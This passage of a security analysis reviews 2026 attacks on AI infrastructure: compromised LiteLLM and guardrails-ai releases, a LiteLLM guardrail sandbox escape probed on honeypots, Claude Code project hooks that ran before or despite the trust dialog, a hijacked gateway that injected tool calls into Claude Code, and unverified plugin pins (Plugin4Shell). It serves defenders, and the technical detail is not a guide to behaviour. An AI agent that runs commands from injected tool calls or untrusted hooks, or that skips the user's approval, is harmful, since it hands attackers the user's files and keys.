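The exposure window was therefore most likely about two and a half hours. If PyPI counted from the first upload, its figure implies a quarantine time about half an hour earlier than the one NHS Digital gives. The second upload came soon after the first, so counting from it would probably explain only part of that gap.

LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts for finding builds that had installed a malicious version. By default, the scripts' search window ends at 12:44 UTC, but according to PyPI's figures, the packages were available for almost half an hour after that. A company that changed only the date in the script could therefore have missed some affected builds.

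### How many organizations the campaign reached

In August 2026, two threat intelligence companies described a collection of files that the attackers had apparently taken from build systems. SOCRadar reported more than 2,500 affected organizations and roughly 434,000 files. It found that 95% of the organizations were in the data before the LiteLLM releases of March 24, and concluded that those releases were the last stage of a five-day collection that began with Trivy.

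Codekeeper's *Trivy Compromise, Not LiteLLM, Drove Most of the March Supply Chain Exposure* attributes a lower figure, 2,188, to SOCRadar and describes it as the number of organizations with records traceable to them. The larger total may include organizations with a weaker link to the files. If the 95% applies to the lower figure, only about 110 organizations first appeared on or after March 24.

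Neither number is a count of confirmed victims. CloudSEK, the other company, told The Hacker News that its material came from confidential sources and that it had assessed the files as belonging to the campaign (*Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations*, 2026). SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that the figures are reconstructed and need independent verification. The same article describes the files as "over 430,000 CI/CD pipelines", which greatly overstates the scale if one pipeline can account for many files. SOCRadar and CloudSEK appear to describe the same material, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

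Trivy had exposed most of these organizations first, so headlines that blame LiteLLM for all 2,500 cases are misleading. But files from build systems may provide little evidence about laptops and servers, where people also installed LiteLLM. The 95% is a share of the organizations in one collection, and the malicious LiteLLM releases could have caused more harm than that collection shows.

### The guardrails-ai release

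Developers can use guardrails-ai, for example, to block answers that contain personal data. The library runs inside the application it protects, so a malicious version can read the prompts and answers that pass through it, along with any keys the application holds. Like the altered Cyberhaven extension, the malicious version needs no extra permissions.

On May 11, 2026, an attacker with a stolen access token published a malicious version, 0.10.1 (CVE-2026-45758). The maintainers detected the release in about two hours, invalidated keys, and reported no evidence of data loss through their own systems.

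That finding only helps establish whether the attacker also took data from the project's own services. The maintainers can examine the accounts, servers and logs they control, but the strength of their finding depends on whether those logs would have recorded a theft and how long they kept them.

It cannot show whether users lost data. Malware in a library runs on the user's machine and can send what it finds straight to the attacker, as the Trivy and LiteLLM malware did, so the maintainers would have no record of that traffic. Each user would have to check whether they installed version 0.10.1, which secrets the application could reach, and where the machine sent data afterwards. Invalidating keys is also of limited help, because a project can cancel only the keys it issued. A stolen cloud or model-provider key keeps working until its owner or issuer revokes it.

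The release was part of a wider wave of attacks in time, though not necessarily in origin. A notice about the company Mistral AI, also titled LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), reports that on the same day researchers discovered malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was Mistral's, and guardrails-ai may have been the other. The evidence connecting TeamPCP to the March attacks does not by itself connect it to this one.

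LiteLLM avoided the May wave because it calls Mistral's service directly instead of installing Mistral's package. A guardrail plugin that uses few outside libraries is also less exposed, because an attacker has fewer publishers to compromise.

According to PyPI, malware in one package can steal tokens from the developers who install it, and the attackers behind such campaigns can then use those tokens to publish malware in more packages. PyPI therefore recommends Trusted Publishers, a system that gives a project's release pipeline a short-lived token for each upload. A thief has to use such a token almost immediately, whereas a long-lived one may still work months later.

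### A key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the March attack. But on October 21, 2026, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). The attacker remains unidentified.

The cause was another incomplete replacement of credentials. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

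On October 10, the attacker used that key to enter the agent tool and found a GitHub token there. The tool needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave full control over all its repositories. A token with narrower permissions would have greatly reduced what the attacker could do next. The attacker used the owner's access to obtain tokens from two engineers.

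Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway. That rule might still have helped, because changing it would have left a more conspicuous trace in the logs.

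Short-lived publishing tokens did not help because the attacker did not need to steal one. The legitimate pipeline requested its token as usual and uploaded the malicious package. The signature did not protect users either, because the attacker controlled the signing process. In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key. This removes a key that someone could steal, though it would not by itself stop an intruder who can start a release.

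The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes, and copies stayed in LiteLLM's Docker registry for almost an hour longer. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, so replacing them the next day would have been too late.

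This time LiteLLM cut off access before it knew the full extent of the theft. It removed every member from its GitHub organization except one trusted account, assumed the attacker had copied every key LiteLLM owned, and began revoking them, including those for outside services. This halted normal work but made it much less likely that an intruder could use an old token to steal its replacement.

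## LiteLLM's custom guardrails: a flaw in the code that runs the checks

In February 2026, the security company X41 D-Sec found a serious flaw, CVE-2026-40217, in LiteLLM's own code, separate from the code attackers had added to the malicious releases. The flaw was in a feature that lets an administrator write a guardrail as a short Python program and test it on the gateway. LiteLLM ran these programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what code can do, but a program could escape it, take control of the gateway and read the keys stored there.

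### What an AI gateway holds

An AI gateway like LiteLLM gives employees and applications keys that work only on the gateway, so they don't need the company's provider keys. Administrators can then set budgets, see who uses which model, and withdraw one person's access without replacing a provider key.

This arrangement puts many secrets in one place. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists the provider keys, the master key that gives full control of the gateway, the database password, and credentials for any tools connected to it. LiteLLM encrypts the keys in its database, but the decryption key is on the same server. Prompts and responses also pass through the gateway, and its logs may contain source code, customer data and pasted passwords. In an incident report dated March 18, 2026, LiteLLM described a bug that could also write users' API keys into the logs in plain text when a custom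 guardrail returned the whole request.

An intruder on the gateway can also change what passes through it. Obsidian's researchers demonstrated this with Claude Code connected to a gateway they had taken over. They replaced the model's response with their own tool call, and Claude Code ran it on the developer's machine.

For the same reason, the gateway is a natural place for guardrails. One check there covers every application that uses the gateway, including those whose developers never thought about guardrails. LiteLLM supports dozens of guardrails, including products from CrowdStrike and Guardrails AI. LiteLLM's v1.81.14 release notes recommend built-in guardrails that run on the gateway because they add little delay and no extra cost.

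### A guardrail written as a program

LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail* describes a feature that lets an administrator write a Python function, which the gateway calls before, during or after each request to a model. The function receives the text, any images and any tool calls. It can allow the request, block it, change its contents, or let it through and record a warning. For example, a function can search each prompt for a US Social Security number and block the request if it finds one.

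An administrator can test a guardrail before putting it into use, since a badly written one could block all of a company's requests. The administrator sends the code and some sample text to a test endpoint, an address on the gateway that runs any program it receives and returns the result.

LiteLLM's home-made sandbox relied on a text filter that blocked any program containing a word from a forbidden list. Such a filter checks how a program is written, which is a poor guide to what the program will do. X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026) reported that a program could get past the filter and run any command on the server.

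The default Docker image made the damage worse because the gateway ran as root. Docker runs a program in a container isolated from the rest of the machine, so root access inside the container does not automatically give control of the whole machine. But the gateway's keys are inside the container. X41 D-Sec's recommended workarounds include running the gateway as an ordinary user, which limits what an intruder can change but doesn't hide the keys the gateway has to read.

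A related flaw, CVE-2026-59821, affected the path for saving guardrails to production. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), this path did not apply the checks that the test endpoint used. LiteLLM therefore ran code under stricter rules in testing than on real traffic.

LiteLLM acknowledged X41 D-Sec's report on February 18 and expected to have a fix by the end of the following week. It merged a first patch on February 24, but the text filter could still be bypassed. X41 D-Sec sent an urgent reminder on March 24, the day the malicious releases appeared on PyPI, but the message to LiteLLM's technical contact bounced. On April 8, the agreed period of secrecy ended and X41 D-Sec published the flaw with working exploit code, although no complete fix was available. The copy on a public mailing list left out the workarounds. Solar Designer (2026) added them about a day later in *Re*, and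 they included blocking outside access to the test endpoint.

### Who could reach the flaw

*GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), OSV's copy of the GitHub advisory, states that reaching the test endpoint "requires a proxy-admin credential in default configurations". Proxy admin is the highest role in LiteLLM, and the master key gives the same access. By this account, an attacker already had to control the gateway's settings.

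Obsidian found two more flaws that let an ordinary user reach the guardrail code. LiteLLM did not check whether the permissions on a user's new key went beyond the user's own role (CVE-2026-47101), and it did not stop users from changing that role (CVE-2026-47102). Before version 1.82.0, the first flaw was enough. From that version on, LiteLLM also checked for the proxy-admin role at the guardrail endpoints, so an ordinary user needed both flaws. Someone who managed a single organization on the gateway needed only the second. Obsidian attributes the chain to a repeated assumption that an earlier layer of the program had already checked the user's rights.

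The advisory and Obsidian's report are both correct, because the advisory describes what the test endpoint was supposed to require and Obsidian describes what an attacker needed in practice.

On some gateways, an attacker did not need an account, because LiteLLM could treat every caller as an administrator if nobody had set a master key. Shriki found in *Off Guard* (2026) that 9.6% of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet either accepted the default master key or required no key. Wiz ran the scan in February 2026. Of the 294 gateways in this group, 191 required no key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*.

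On those gateways, anyone who could connect could exploit a flaw that officially required administrator access. The scan does not show how many ran a version with the guardrail flaw, which first appeared in 1.81.8. The scan did not cover gateways inside company networks, so the 9.6% figure should not be applied to all LiteLLM installations. Wiz finds LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments.

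### Why the severity scores differ

The scores for CVE-2026-40217 depend mainly on the attacker's assumed access. X41 D-Sec gave it 8.7, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026), the official record, gives 8.8. Both scores are for an attacker with low privileges, roughly those of an ordinary account. OSV lists the 8.8 and a second score of 7.5, which uses a newer version of the scale and is for a more difficult attack that requires high privileges.

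The 8.8 score assumes that an attacker needs only low privileges, but the advisory says they need a proxy-admin credential. Changing only that assumption to high privileges would lower the score to 7.2. Low privileges were still a realistic assumption as long as ordinary users could make themselves administrators. Obsidian scored the whole chain at 9.9, which was a better guide for a company whose gateway had many users.

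The scores for CVE-2026-59821 are all based on an attacker with high privileges and differ mainly in how severe they rate the harm. MITRE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) gives 2.1 and GitLab gives 4.7, both assuming low harm. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives 7.2 because the attacker can run any Python code inside the gateway and read its secrets.

Red Hat's score is more convincing, because code running on the server can copy the provider keys, cloud credentials and database password. A thief could keep using these elsewhere after the company had blocked the administrator's account. The best argument for a low score is that an administrator already has wide powers over the gateway, but those powers are meant to cover only its settings and use.

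### What Zenity's decoys recorded

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the test endpoint on its honeypots between April 15 and May 24, 2026. Honeypots are decoys that imitate real systems and record what visitors try to do. On the first day, 520 identical requests arrived, each containing a harmless program that returned a fixed value. A successful reply would have shown the sender that the key worked and that the server ran submitted code.

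The senders tried 47 different keys, all resembling the examples in LiteLLM's documentation, and 64 requests had no key. They were evidently looking for gateways whose owners had never changed the default key.

In May, other addresses sent malicious programs. Some tried to copy the gateway's environment variables, where LiteLLM keeps provider keys and the master key, and others tried to run commands on the server. Zenity planted a fake secret in its own copy of LiteLLM 1.83.0 and replayed the captured programs there. The text filter stopped the simplest kind, but two others got through. One returned the fake secret and the other ran its command.

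Zenity writes that the first probes arrived on April 15, the day the fix shipped. LiteLLM merged the fix into its source code that day, but Obsidian dates the stable release to April 22. April 22 is the more likely release date, because the release notes list a Claude model whose identifier contains the date April 16. Users who waited for stable releases therefore had no complete fix when the probing began.

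The recordings are good evidence that people tried to exploit the flaw, had working programs to do it, and wanted the keys. They do not show whether anyone broke into a real company's gateway. The number of attackers is also unclear, since one person with a script could have sent all 520 probes, and Zenity counted only eight source addresses. Decoys on the internet mostly attract people who scan for exposed systems. Obsidian's chain begins with an ordinary account on a company's internal gateway, and someone with such an account would have had no reason to contact the decoys.

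In June, CISA's entry in MITRE's record for this flaw still listed only proof-of-concept exploitation. That is consistent with Zenity's findings if CISA had not seen the attempts against decoys or did not count them. According to Shriki, CISA did add another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-59822, to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* also recorded attacks on it. That flaw gave access to the gateway's connected tools without a valid key, which probably made it more attractive to attackers than one that required guessing the master key.

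### The fix and its version numbers

LiteLLM replaced the text filter with RestrictedPython, a library that accepts only a subset of Python. Zenity calls the result a "real" sandbox, but RestrictedPython's documentation states that the library "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment". A restricted program can still call any function that the surrounding software makes available, so the safety of the new design depends on which functions LiteLLM provides.

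LiteLLM now lists functions that guardrail code can use to match patterns, handle text and make web requests, and it does not allow the code to open files or import other code. It stops a check after 30 seconds by default and blocks web requests to private network addresses unless an administrator permits them. A guardrail can still send the text it checks to a public server, as it must to use an outside moderation service. A company that uses a guardrail therefore has to trust the guardrail's author with its prompts.

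The advisory gives two version numbers for the fix. Its text says 1.83.11, but its list of affected versions ends just before 1.83.10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026) repeated the mismatch in July. The correct version is 1.83.10. LiteLLM's *v1.83.10* release notes include the change to RestrictedPython, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) gives the same version. LiteLLM took three releases to fix every flaw in Obsidian's chain.

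| Version | What it fixed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82.0 | Production guardrails got the test endpoint's checks, and only proxy admins could submit code | Programs could still get past the text filter, and users could still make themselves administrators |
| 1.83.10 | RestrictedPython replaced the text filter, and users could no longer change their own role | Users could still give their keys too many permissions in some ways |
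| 1.83.14 | LiteLLM closed the remaining gaps in key permissions | None of the flaws in Obsidian's chain |

A company that upgraded to 1.82.0 because of CVE-2026-59821 was therefore still exposed to CVE-2026-40217. The threat intelligence service OffSeq (2026) describes a later critical flaw that affects all of these versions, so none of them is a safe choice now.

### Guardrails as programs and guardrails as rules

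LiteLLM's custom guardrail feature accepts programs and runs them, which makes it a code-execution service even if its developers think of it as a settings page. It ran on the same server that held a company's AI keys. When the sandbox failed, anyone with permission to edit a guardrail could take control of that server.

A rule language would avoid this problem. The developer decides which conditions and actions exist, and the administrator chooses among them, for example by blocking any prompt that matches a pattern. If the language has no way to open a file or start a program, an administrator cannot write a rule that does so. The code that reads the rules can still contain bugs, but an attacker would have to find one before running any code. LiteLLM already has a guardrail that works this way, using allow and deny rules to control which tools a model may call.

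For common checks, the loss of flexibility would be small. LiteLLM's documentation for custom code gives seven full examples. Five look for a pattern or apply a built-in test, then block or edit the text, and a sixth combines several such steps. A simple rule language could handle all six. The seventh sends text to an outside moderation service and acts on the reply. This can also be done through LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, where the check runs on a separate server that returns one of three answers, so the check's code doesn't have to run beside the gateway's keys.

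Rules are less suitable for unusual checks, such as calculating whether a 16-digit number is a valid card number. The developer could add a built-in test for this, but administrators would have to wait for it, whereas they can write custom code the same afternoon. Custom code is useful here, but most companies probably need it too rarely to justify running submitted programs on the gateway.

Giving someone LiteLLM's administrator role would still be risky even if the guardrails were changed to rules. According to Obsidian Security, administrators can also register tool servers that the gateway starts as programs on its own machine, and this still allowed code execution in version 1.88.0. Obsidian considers this a trade-off rather than a bug, and advises companies to treat anyone with the proxy-admin role as having control of the host.

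## Claude Code hooks set by a project's own files

LiteLLM's custom guardrails come from administrators, but Claude Code also runs hooks from the settings file of the project a user opens, which a stranger may have written. On February 25, 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed three flaws in how Claude Code handled these files. In one, a project's hooks ran after a warning that did not mention them. In the other two, settings took effect before the user agreed to trust the project. Anthropic had already fixed all three, but related flaws appeared in March and April.

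### Why a project carries settings

Programmers usually share a project as a Git repository, and each downloads a copy. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* advises teams to keep a Claude Code settings file in the repository so that everyone gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. One programmer can then write a hook that blocks changes to production files, and colleagues get it without any setup.

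Because a hook is a command, anyone who can change the repository can add a command that runs on other people's machines. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three ways an attacker could do this: include the hook settings in a proposed change that otherwise looks ordinary, publish a useful-looking project of their own, or take over a developer's account inside a company. They add that developers tend to see settings files as harmless metadata and rarely review them as carefully as code.

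### Check Point's three findings

The researchers first tested a project hook that opened the calculator when a session started. Claude Code displayed a prompt to confirm that they trusted the files in the folder, which mentioned that it might execute files "with your permission". They agreed, expecting a second prompt before any command ran because Claude Code required approval for the model's own shell commands, but the calculator opened immediately. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) attributes this flaw to an insufficient warning. Anthropic fixed it by rewriting the warning, but the hooks still run once the user agrees.

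The second flaw involved tool servers, which a project can also define. Anthropic's new warning covered them, but Claude Code let a project's own settings file approve the project's servers in advance. In the researchers' test, the server's command ran before the user had answered the trust dialog. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that these servers run only after the user approves them, whatever the project's settings contain.

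The third flaw exposed the user's API key, which Anthropic uses to identify and bill the user. A project could change where Claude Code sent its requests. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust dialog, each containing the key in readable form, so a malicious project could direct the key to an attacker's server. After the fix, Claude Code sends no requests until the user agrees.

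| Finding | Advisory | Reported | Fixed | First fixed version | Score (CVSS 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran after an unclear warning | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | 1.0.87 | 8.7 |
| Tool servers started before consent | CVE-2025-59536 | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | 1.0.111 | 8.7 |
| Requests leaked the API key before consent | CVE-2026-21852 | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | 2.0.65 | 5.3 |

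The advisories are easy to confuse because the title of Check Point's report gives two CVE numbers for three findings. GitLab lists the hook flaw only by its GitHub advisory number, with no CVE number. A shorter Check Point summary assigns CVE-2025-59536 to the tool servers, but it also suggests that a project's hooks could run without any action beyond launching Claude Code. In the full report, the user first had to accept the trust dialog.

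Some reports give 8.8 for the first two flaws because they use an older version of the scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists both scores. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025) gives the hook flaw 8.7, and NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) gives the tool-server flaw the same score. The two 8.7 scores rest on identical assumptions, so they don't distinguish a flaw that required the user to accept a warning from one that did not.

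The severity score of 5.3 in NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* seems low. It assumes the flaw harms only the system that contains it, but an attacker would use a stolen key on Anthropic's servers. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a key could give access to files that anyone on a team had uploaded to a shared workspace. An attacker could also run up charges on the account. On the day the advisory appeared, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* listed no known exploitation.

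### Settings that took effect before the trust decision

In all three flaws, a project's settings had effects that the user had not knowingly accepted. The trust dialog is supposed to come first, and Claude Code should not rely on the project's files until the user accepts it. In the second and third flaws, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and acted on them before the user had answered. In the hook flaw, the user had accepted the dialog but did not know what that allowed.

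Anthropic's fixes make Claude Code wait for the user's decision before it acts. But a program that reads many settings at startup can act too early on any of them. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes this error in two kinds of project setting, hooks and a script for obtaining an API key. In Check Point's test, the hook ran only after the user clicked, so the behavior may have differed between versions.

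Two more cases followed in 2026, both with a score of 7.7. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), published on March 19, explains that Claude Code read the permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. If a project set the mode that skips permission prompts, the dialog never appeared. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has ignored that mode in project files since version 2.1.257. This is a sturdier fix than reversing those two steps, because it still works if someone later gets the order wrong.

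In the other case, Claude Code relied on a file inside the repository to work out which folder it was in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068*, a malicious repository could make Claude Code treat it as a folder the user already trusted, and its hooks then ran without a dialog. The flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83. The order of steps was correct, but the trust decision depended on data the attacker controlled.

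Claude Code saves the user's answer to the dialog for the directory, and Anthropic's description does not tie that answer to the settings the directory held at the time. A hook that arrives later in a colleague's update would therefore take effect without a new prompt, even if the dialog works as intended. Claude Code also normally picks up changes to hooks during a session.

The dialog appears only in interactive sessions. Anthropic indicates that in automated runs, such as those in a build pipeline, project hooks can run in a folder that nobody has trusted. The dialog therefore does not protect a pipeline that runs Claude Code on changes proposed by strangers.

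Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026), published on May 7, reported that later versions of Claude Code had dropped the warning about tool servers from the trust dialog. It also found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all started a project's tool servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. Anthropic's current documentation describes a separate approval prompt for these servers, with exceptions for some sessions. Either Claude Code has changed since May or Adversa AI's test fell under one of the exceptions.

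Backslash Security points out that a project's file can still change the address to which Claude Code sends requests for the model. The user now has to trust the folder first, but no second prompt shows the new address.

### Refusing and approving

In Check Point's test, the command the hook ran did the harm, and the hook returned no decision to Claude Code, so rules about what a hook may decide would not have helped. Such rules matter for the agent's own actions, because a hook's decision can affect how much control the user keeps over those actions.

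A hook that runs before a tool call can refuse the call, send it to the permission prompt or approve it. If several hooks return different decisions, Claude Code uses the most restrictive one. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a refusal overrides even a rule that would otherwise allow the call. A hook that can only refuse calls cannot expand what the agent is able to do. It may mistakenly block a harmless action, which delays the agent, or miss a dangerous one, which then goes to the normal permission step as it would have without the hook.

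Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes one exception, in which a mod, the type of plugin that runs inside Claude Code's own process, can sometimes approve a call that a hook has refused. This applies on machines without an organization's managed settings, in sessions that don't use a Team or Enterprise login, so an individual user's guardrail hook is easier to override than a company's.

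A hook's approval cannot override a rule that forbids a call or always requires asking the user. Without such a rule, the approval skips the ordinary permission prompt, and the call runs without the user's consent. Most possible actions have no specific rule, and for those the prompt is the user's main protection in Manual mode.

Another type of hook runs when Claude Code is about to ask for permission, and can answer for the user. Anthropic's example approves only the end of the planning stage. Anthropic advises keeping such hooks as narrow as possible, because one without a filter would approve every permission prompt for a tool, including those for file changes and shell commands. The hook can also switch the session to a mode that accepts file edits automatically, so a single answer can affect many later actions.

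Hooks can also rewrite a tool call. This is a problem in auto mode, where a separate model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions, because that model has checked only the original call. Claude Code can therefore deny the rewritten call until the model has checked it.

Red Hat (2026) reports that PromptArmor's malicious hook got past the approval prompt in an attack that stole the user's files.

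### Who can add, change or disable hooks

Anthropic's current documentation lists six main places where someone can define a hook.

| Where the hook is defined | Who controls it | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| User settings | The user | All the user's projects on that machine |
| Shared project settings | Anyone who can change the repository | Every copy of the project, normally after its user trusts the folder |
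| Local project settings | The user | One project on that machine |
| A plugin | The plugin's publisher | Wherever a user or organization has enabled the plugin |
| A skill or subagent file | Whoever writes the file, which may be part of a project | For the rest of the session once someone invokes the skill, or while the subagent is running |
| Managed settings | The organization's administrators | Wherever the organization's policy applies |

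Claude Code combines hooks from different places, so a project cannot remove a user's hook by defining another. A menu lists every active hook, with its source and what it runs. But the menu is available only once a session is running, and a startup hook may already have run by then. Donenfeld and Vanunu therefore recommend inspecting a project's settings folders before opening it.

Claude Code has no switch for a single hook, so the user has to delete it or disable them all. Project settings take precedence over user settings, so if a user disables all hooks in their own settings, a project's file can turn them back on unless the user also disables them for that project or on the command line. The same order appears to let a project turn off the user's hooks, including guardrails. This is a poor arrangement for a safety control because whoever writes the project's settings can override those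 of the person whose machine is at risk.

Organizations have stronger options. No user or project setting can disable the hooks in managed settings, and administrators can block all hooks from users, projects and plugins, except plugins that the organization has forced on. A looser option blocks hooks from users' and projects' settings files but allows those from plugins and managed settings, so its protection depends on which plugins employees may install.

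### When a shared hook is worth the risk

Shared hooks benefit a team. New colleagues get the team's safety checks when they first download the project, and the checks can be tailored to it, for example by protecting the folder that holds its database changes. The hooks also work in cloud sessions, which run on another machine and don't read the user's personal settings. Because the hooks are in the repository, colleagues can review each change to them and see who made it.

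The added risk is also smaller than it first appears when colleagues trust each other. They already run the repository's build scripts and tests on their own machines, so anyone who can add a hook could usually run code there anyway. The team still has to review its settings file as carefully as those scripts.

Shared hooks are better at catching an agent's mistakes than at enforcing policy. A colleague can disable them in local settings, and a hook that runs only on the file-editing tools does not stop the agent from changing the same file with a shell command. If a company needs a rule that its own staff cannot override, it should put the rule in managed settings.

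The argument about build scripts is much weaker for a stranger's project. Someone may download it just to have the agent explain the code, without intending to run any of it. The project's hooks would be of little use to this person, since they mostly enforce another team's conventions, but running them would give the stranger's commands access to the person's files.

Some other tools let users work on a project without trusting it. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* recommends that users of its VS Code editor leave a folder in Restricted Mode when in doubt. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes a similar mode in Bob, its AI coding tool. In an untrusted folder, Bob does not load the project's settings or connect to the project's tool servers, and it asks before running any tool. A team can still use the shared settings in its own repository if it trusts them, and someone can read unfamiliar code without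 accepting the project's commands.

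## Plugin4Shell: pinned plugins whose contents were not checked

A marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit that its reviewers have read, but the pin works only if the user's agent harness checks that it installed that commit. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, reported that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit without making this check. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the reviewed commit. By the time of the disclosure, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw, Copilot had no fix, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI.

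### What a harness must do to honor a pin

Keyhound, an invented example, is a guardrail plugin that searches an agent's tool calls for passwords. Its author keeps the code in a public Git repository. A marketplace's reviewers read the code at one commit, approve it, and record the commit's 40-character hash in their catalogue. Users can then expect to receive the code the reviewers read, even if the author, or someone who has stolen the author's password, later changes the repository.

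The marketplace can't guarantee this alone, because its catalogue holds only Keyhound's address and hash. The harness fetches the code, often from a server that the marketplace doesn't run, and has to do five things:

1. Request the commit that the catalogue names.
2. Receive the files.
3. Compute the identifier of the commit that arrived.
4. Compare it with the hash in the catalogue.
5. If the two differ, stop and install nothing.

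Requesting a specific commit doesn't guarantee receiving it, because the result also depends on the server and on how Git interprets the request. For example, according to Anthropic, AWS CodeCommit can't supply a commit by its hash, so the catalogue also has to name a branch or tag that contains the commit. The comparison in step 4 works the same way with every host because it depends only on what was received.

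### The missing comparison

AIR found that the four agents fetched the code but did not compare its commit hash with the one in the catalogue. An attacker's replacement code has a valid but different commit hash, so the comparison would have exposed it.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix. After fetching the plugin, the harness checks which commit is in the plugin's folder and aborts if it doesn't match the pin. Without that line, the harness reported a clean install at the pinned commit, with no sign of tampering. It evidently treated the hash it had requested as the hash it had installed.

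AIR describes this as a single design error repeated across the industry. Gemini CLI's fault differed in its details, but the same comparison would have caught it. The developers may have assumed, without noticing, that Git always returns what a program asks for, as it does in ordinary use.

The error is in the harness, so no marketplace can fully fix it. AIR says a marketplace can reduce the risk for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which has a restriction that some other hosts lack. That would exclude other hosts the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI users.

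### How accurate "zero-click" is

AIR describes the flaw as zero-click remote code execution that requires no user interaction. The "zero-click" label is accurate for some users, but it refers only to whether the victim has to do anything.

The attacker first needs control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. Gaining control is much harder than sending the malicious email in the Symantec case, which anyone could do, but it is still realistic. AIR describes earlier research, which it called SkillJacking, in which repository takeovers affected 925 skills in use on 134,000 agents.

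AIR said in its headline that the flaw affected "millions of agents", which is probably the number of people who run these programs. Far fewer people could have received replaced code, because they would have needed a pinned plugin from a repository that an attacker controlled. For three of the four agents, that repository apparently also had to be hosted outside GitHub.

What the user has to do for the attack to work depends mostly on whether automatic updates are on. If the plugin is already on the user's disk, the replacement code arrives only when the harness fetches the plugin again. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026), a German technology blogger's account, limits the no-click claim to users with automatic updates turned on.

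Even before the fix, Claude Code updated plugins automatically by default only if they came from Anthropic's official marketplaces, according to an April copy of Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces*. But Anthropic accepts submissions from outside developers to its official marketplace. If such a plugin was stored in its developer's repository, a user could have received replaced code just by starting Claude Code. Plugins stored in Anthropic's own repository, such as security-guidance, had no commit pin to bypass.

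GitHub describes similar defaults for Copilot CLI. Plugins from its built-in marketplace update at the start of each session in a trusted folder, but not in automated builds. Users and administrators can turn on automatic updates for other marketplaces, but a project's settings can't. This limit is good because it prevents a stranger's repository from turning on automatic updates on a user's machine.

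In May 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a preview feature that lets administrators choose plugins for Copilot CLI to install whenever employees sign in. An employee could then receive a replaced plugin without having chosen or updated it.

"Zero-click" is therefore correct for someone whose harness updates plugins automatically or whose employer installs them. Everyone else had to install or update a plugin before the flaw could affect them. That requirement gave them little protection, because installing a reviewed and pinned plugin follows security advice and involved no unusual prompt or suspicious link that could have warned them.

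### The vendors' responses

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and reported it to all four vendors in June. On September 27, ten days after the disclosure, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages.

| Agent | Response | What the vendor's public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179; Anthropic confirmed this to AIR on June 17 | A release dated June 16, whose notes do not mention the fix |
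| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on August 12 | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry that describes the check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google confirmed this on August 4 | Google moved consumer users to another program, Antigravity CLI, in June |

The nine notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 cover matters such as connection drops, scrolling and plugin loading speed. Anthropic had a good reason not to mention the missing check in June, because a note would have pointed attackers to the same flaw in three unfixed products. That reason was much weaker after AIR published. According to Digital Matters, no vendor had issued an advisory by September 18, and the flaw had no CVE number. Many companies use CVE numbers to find outdated software, so their tools would not have flagged an old version of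 Claude Code or Codex for this flaw.

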